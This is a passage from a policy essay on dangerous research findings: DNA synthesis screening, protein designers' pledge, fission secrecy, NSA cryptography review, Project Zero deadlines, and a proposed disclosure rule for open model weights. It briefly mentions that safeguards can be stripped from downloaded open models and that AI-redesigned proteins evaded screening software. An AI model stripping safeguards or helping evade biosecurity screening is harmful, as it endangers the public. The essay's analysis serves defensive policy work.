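The companies began to regulate themselves soon afterward. In 2008, an association founded by five German manufacturers drafted a code, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Under the code, software would compare each order with a public database of DNA sequences, and an expert would identify the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order. But experts' time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling.

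In 2009 leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers. The consortium has 36 members and about 80 percent of the market, according to Berman, but its protocol has no legal force. The market share may be out of date, since the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* traces the 80 percent figure to the consortium's own 2017 estimate.

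Even an accurate market share for suppliers that screen would be a poor measure of safety, because an attacker could look for one that doesn't. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without announcing it, but researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

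Membership in the consortium doesn't guarantee that a supplier will catch dangerous orders either. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments that would have been enough to reconstruct the virus's genome, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. The members had agreed to a common procedure, but apparently nobody had been checking how well it worked.

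Screening is also a collective-action problem, like the one described earlier for developers who skip safety tests. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University warns that the market favors companies that don't screen, because they can charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because careful companies pay for protection that careless ones undermine.

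### Turning a voluntary protocol into a duty

Governments have begun to support the protocol with rules, mostly aimed at buyers. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a 2024 framework required scientists with US life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen, but the executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026.

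NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new policy. Scientists with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that a federal standards agency, NIST, has verified;
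- verify its customers' identities and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get around their screening, which addresses the failure that the 1918 influenza test exposed. Certified benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

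*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US Issues New Rules Regulating Synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) relays specialists' views from *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers. Gronvall notes that the rules do not cover machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

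The largest gap is that private buyers are exempt. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to start screening. In January 2026 two U.S. senators introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Congress had not passed it or a similar House bill when the NTI analysis came out in November.

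The proposal has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favor of a legal requirement to screen, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a good commercial reason to sign, because a law would make their competitors pay for screening too, while the AI companies would bear none of the cost.

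Elsewhere, the European Union and New Zealand have proposed binding duties, while Britain's guidance is voluntary. Export controls are the main legal constraint in most countries, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. They penalize companies for shipping dangerous material abroad without a license but do little to restrict domestic sales.

### The protein designers' pledge

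The biologists' norm closest to a limit on open-weight models is a 2024 pledge by scientists who use AI to design proteins. It grew out of an October 2023 meeting held by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* counted more than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries among the signatories. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) puts the number of signatories at 154 by March 15, 2024, and the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* puts the 2024 total at over 170. All the signatories lead research teams, so the pledge also reaches people who didn't sign it.

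*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* summarizes the ten commitments the signatories made. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to evaluate the risks of their models. According to GeekWire, they are supposed to do these evaluations before releasing a model. They also agreed to report worrying research practices and to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. They generally favor open access to models but, according to The Decoder, accept restrictions on systems with unresolved risks.

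This commitment is close to a release rule written by the people it would bind, but it sets no threshold for restricting a model. The scientists who built the model review it themselves, and they don't have to show the result to anyone outside the laboratory. A signatory who published a dangerous model without a review would risk embarrassment only if colleagues found out.

None of the published descriptions of the pledge mentions an audit, a penalty or a way to remove a signatory, and Rosetta Commons calls it voluntary. It is therefore hard to tell whether signatories have kept their promises. Some developers of biological models have left viral data out of training, but they could have done so without a pledge. The commitment on buying DNA is the easiest to verify because purchases leave invoices, and the new federal policy will make it compulsory for signatories with US life-science grants.

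The pledge's supporters did not expect promises to be enough. The signatories called DNA manufacture a "key biosecurity checkpoint", since a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. A follow-up meeting in January 2025 produced recommendations for funders and policymakers as well as scientists, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

### Which of these pressures would work on open-weight models?

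Biologists' norms gained force when someone could withhold money, publication, laboratory space or materials. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Who applied pressure | How it worked in biology | Nearest counterpart for open-weight models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | The NIH makes its safety rules a condition of grants | Research grants and public supercomputers | Large companies pay for their own training |
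| Journals | *Science* and *Nature* held the H5N1 papers for months | Model hubs | A developer can post weights on its own website |
| Laboratories | Biosafety committees oversee experiments | Review committees inside companies | Committee members may gain from a release, and a hobbyist has no committee |
| Suppliers | DNA manufacturers check orders and customers | Suppliers of chips and cloud computing | A finished small model can run on a laptop |

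Funding has been the most dependable source of pressure on academic biologists to follow the rules, because almost all of them need grants repeatedly. The same pressure would work on publicly funded projects like Apertus, but not on Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The DNA policy suggests a way to influence companies that take no grants. Washington restricted which manufacturers its grant recipients could buy from, rather than regulating the manufacturers directly. Governments, universities and hospitals could likewise agree to use open-weight models only from developers that submit to outside review before release. A company that wanted those customers would have a reason to accept review even for a model it gives away, since many developers earn money from hosting and support. As with the DNA policy, the rule would have the least effect on the developers that most need review, because those with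 no interest in such customers could ignore it.

Journals had more influence over scientists than model hubs now have over developers. Editors read a paper before publishing it, and scientists need prestigious publications to advance their careers, whereas developers can manage without a hub.

DNA suppliers offer the most useful protection for biology because they can still refuse orders after a model's weights are public. Someone who downloads a protein model, restores the viral data its developers left out and designs a dangerous molecule will still need DNA, and a supplier can refuse the order without knowing which model produced the design. Comprehensive DNA screening would therefore make it safer to publish biological models, but it would have to recognize new designs as well as known pathogens. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies in which AI-redesigned proteins evaded screening software,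 and updated software was still unreliable when the sequences arrived in fragments.

Hacking has no such checkpoint. An attacker can run a model's attack code as soon as the model writes it, and needs only a computer and a vulnerable target. A community therefore has to rely more on limiting hacking ability before release, while for biology it can divide the safeguards between developers and the companies that make DNA.

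## How do physics, cryptography and computer security treat dangerous findings?

Biologists have often slowed dangerous work by withholding money or materials. Physicists, cryptographers and computer security researchers have more often had to decide what to do with an existing finding that someone else might soon repeat. A developer with finished weights faces much the same decision.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

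In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus (fission). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried for more than five years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction grows and might power a bomb. Whether uranium could sustain such a reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which only a few laboratories could measure.

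Szilard wanted those laboratories to keep the answer to themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first responded to the idea with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming it was real until somebody showed otherwise.

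On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that physicists might need to stop publishing and said he would cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Germany had just occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

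At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would show who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

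Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact backed, as far as he knew, by only two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for its work on nuclear power. A mistaken American news item had also led the team to think that the Washington group had already announced its result.

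On April 22 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. One laboratory's refusal had undone an agreement among nearly all the others, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

### The committee that reviewed physics papers

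A second attempt succeeded a year later, when France was falling to Germany. Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, asking them to send him any fission papers they were unsure about publishing. His subcommittee would read the papers, and he would tell the editors whether to publish. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

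At least one of the secrets may have mattered a great deal. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but withheld it after a senior colleague also asked. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might have changed the course of the war.

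The physicists also overlooked some dangerous findings. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper on making neptunium, the first step toward plutonium, because its authors hadn't seen the connection with fission. When American nuclear physicists did stop publishing, their silence helped Soviet physicists infer that the United States had a secret program.

Breit had advantages that a review board for open weights would lack. The war had persuaded skeptics, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and physicists who delayed publication lost little except credit, which he promised to restore. A company that holds back a model also loses customers, and it can release one without going through an editor.

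### The NSA's voluntary review

In cryptography, the study of codes, a further difficulty is that the reviewer may want to use the findings. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing powerful encryption methods, some of which the NSA might have trouble breaking.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the conflict that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned the organizers of a conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms-export law. The conference went ahead. The government also put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. Davida could have gone to prison for two years for describing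 the device. The government withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

A nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish even if the panel sided with the agency. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could be a step toward a compulsory one.

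By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. The workload was manageable because the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. But the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, especially as private companies took an interest in the field.

The growth of commercial cryptography probably did the most to weaken voluntary review, because it brought in people who had customers to serve and were not used to consulting the NSA. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law-review article, concluded that the review had failed. It could keep a paper secret only if everyone with a copy agreed to withhold it. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a copy had already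 gone to an outside reader and soon appeared on the internet.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

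The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The public has no such way to check the December findings.

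Without details, speculation grew increasingly dire, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Another expert inferred a likely target from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove, so even a warning without details can give attackers a clue. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades and outages. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

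The NSA may now have more influence than it had in 1981. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on code-breaking at the agency's request. Its anonymous sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. A day later, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed that it had asked for a pause, so it is unclear how much of the restraint is voluntary.

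Secrecy may not last long in either case. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third probably can. The end of June 2027 is almost seven months after the announcement, and open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in hacking within about that time. If the lag is the same in mathematics, which nobody has shown, a model that can find the weaknesses might be available for anyone to download before even these two companies finish switching. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their own models helping with such attacks, but anyone who downloads an open model could remove similar safeguards from it.

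### Deadlines in computer security

Security researchers handle dangerous flaws through a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company or project that can repair it, allows time for a patch, and then publishes the details.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to release a patch. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* then gives users another 30 days to install the patch before the team publishes the details. If a company releases a patch on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, although it may wait when a patch is due within 14 days. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

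The team adopted the deadline because companies had often been slow to repair flaws without one. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade its researchers had let the company responsible for the software choose the publication date. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Delay is dangerous because attackers often find the same flaws. If attackers have a 3 percent chance of finding a flaw each month, they have a 17 percent chance of finding it before a repair that takes six months, and a 9 percent chance if the repair takes three.

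With a deadline, a company can't delay a repair indefinitely without customers learning about it. The researcher, in turn, gives up the attention that immediate publication would bring. Because every company gets the same deadline, the researcher also can't easily punish one or favor another. By July 2025, companies had met the deadline for 95.5 percent of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero counted. The team had granted longer extensions in only ten cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

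Publishing an unpatched flaw could still hurt users. Project Zero replies that its reports usually contain only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. AI has weakened this argument, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published patches into working attacks. Less skilled attackers can now exploit the days between a patch's release and its installation.

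In 2025 the team also began trying out earlier notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the company and product affected and gives the date the deadline expires, but keeps the technical details private (Willis, 2025). In December, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI described a broad danger without naming the affected algorithms or setting a date for publishing the rest.

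### When does publication help defenders?

The routine works well for software partly because software is easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against assuming that the same is true of their field. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

An attacker gains little from a publication if they could have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Defenders gain most if they didn't already know about the danger, a good remedy exists, and they can spread it easily. The table applies these tests to four of the paper's examples and to the December findings.

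| Finding | Is there a remedy? | How does it spread? | Does publishing the details help defenders more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates | Often, once the patch is ready |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Replace the system of locks | Someone must change the locks by hand | Doubtful |
| A method for making a virus that resists vaccines | Perhaps none | – | Probably not |
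| Software that imitates a person's voice | People stop trusting familiar voices | Slowly, at a cost to ordinary life | Doubtful |
| The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 | Newer standards | Over months or years | Probably not until most systems have switched |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI research, and more often than in computer security. This is mainly because AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In 2019, for example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding of net harm to security wouldn't settle whether to publish.

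The argument needs some adjustment for today's models, because the 2020 debate was largely about fake text and much of the current worry is about hacking, where patches do exist. But publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws gives attackers a supply of them, rather than a single flaw that everybody can work on fixing. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

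They disagree with the developers who judge releases by marginal risk. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make, and should not excuse a publication because someone else will soon publish the same thing or because it adds little to existing work. This would catch the series of small steps that marginal-risk tests can miss. The argument is less persuasive when an equally capable model is already available for download.

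### Project Glasswing

Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit vulnerabilities without human help. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. It did not offer the model to the general public.

This was a sensible compromise by Shevlane and Dafoe's tests. Software flaws can be fixed, and popular programs can update themselves, so defenders could make good use of a head start. Publishing the weights would have helped attackers who couldn't build such a model themselves. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That strengthens the case for keeping the model from attackers, but also suggests defenders may have gained less than Anthropic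 hoped.

The head start was short, and only the defenders Anthropic chose got it. A small hospital, for example, depends on its suppliers to find flaws and on its own staff to install the patches. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, saying it would initially limit the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

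Both companies could widen access gradually because they kept the weights. An open-weight developer could do the same before publication by letting defenders use the model on its servers instead of sending them the weights.

### A disclosure rule for model weights

A similar rule for open weights would need someone to notify, a fix to prepare and a date.

Someone who finds a software flaw reports it to whoever maintains the software, but when a model can attack thousands of programs, there is no single maintainer to warn. The model's developer could notify a government testing body such as AISI and give the maintainers of widely used software early access to the model through its own servers. The Open Secure AI Alliance could help reach those maintainers. For a biology model, the developer would also need to warn the companies that screen DNA orders. At least one recipient should have no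 interest in exploiting what it learns, which is a reason not to rely on the NSA alone.

Defenders would have to make many separate repairs, and some would probably be late. If they found 1,000 flaws and repaired them as reliably as companies meet Project Zero's deadline, about 45 would still be unrepaired on the day of publication. An attacker needs only one that works against the chosen target. If no remedy exists, as with some viruses, delaying release achieves little by itself, and the developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private.

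Setting the publication date is harder. Project Zero publishes automatically because the threat of publication makes companies fix their flaws. With model weights, automatic publication could expose a hospital to attack because its supplier was late with a repair, and nobody could reverse the release. But without a date, a temporary precaution can become permanent secrecy. A reasonable compromise is to have independent reviewers decide on a fixed day. If the danger is hacking, they would approve publication unless they could name important unfinished repairs and set a new date. If the danger has no remedy, they would refuse unless the developer had new evidence that the model was safe to publish.

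Suppose a developer notifies defenders on day 0 and opens its servers to them. Within a week it announces the type of risk and the review date, without describing particular flaws. Maintainers have until day 90 to prepare patches and users have another 30 days to install them, so the reviewers decide on day 120. That is a long wait for a company whose rivals are only months behind. But if defenders have already spent six months using an equally capable closed model, the reviewers could count that time and might approve the open one at once, provided they had evidence that maintainers had used those months to make repairs.

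The date would also have to bind competing developers, or one of them could publish first, as Joliot did. Szilard's plan protected scientists' claims to a discovery by recording when they submitted their papers, and a registry could do the same for a model its developer agreed to hold back. Credit wouldn't replace lost customers, but defenders could pay for early access to the model while its developer waits, much as Szilard suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication.
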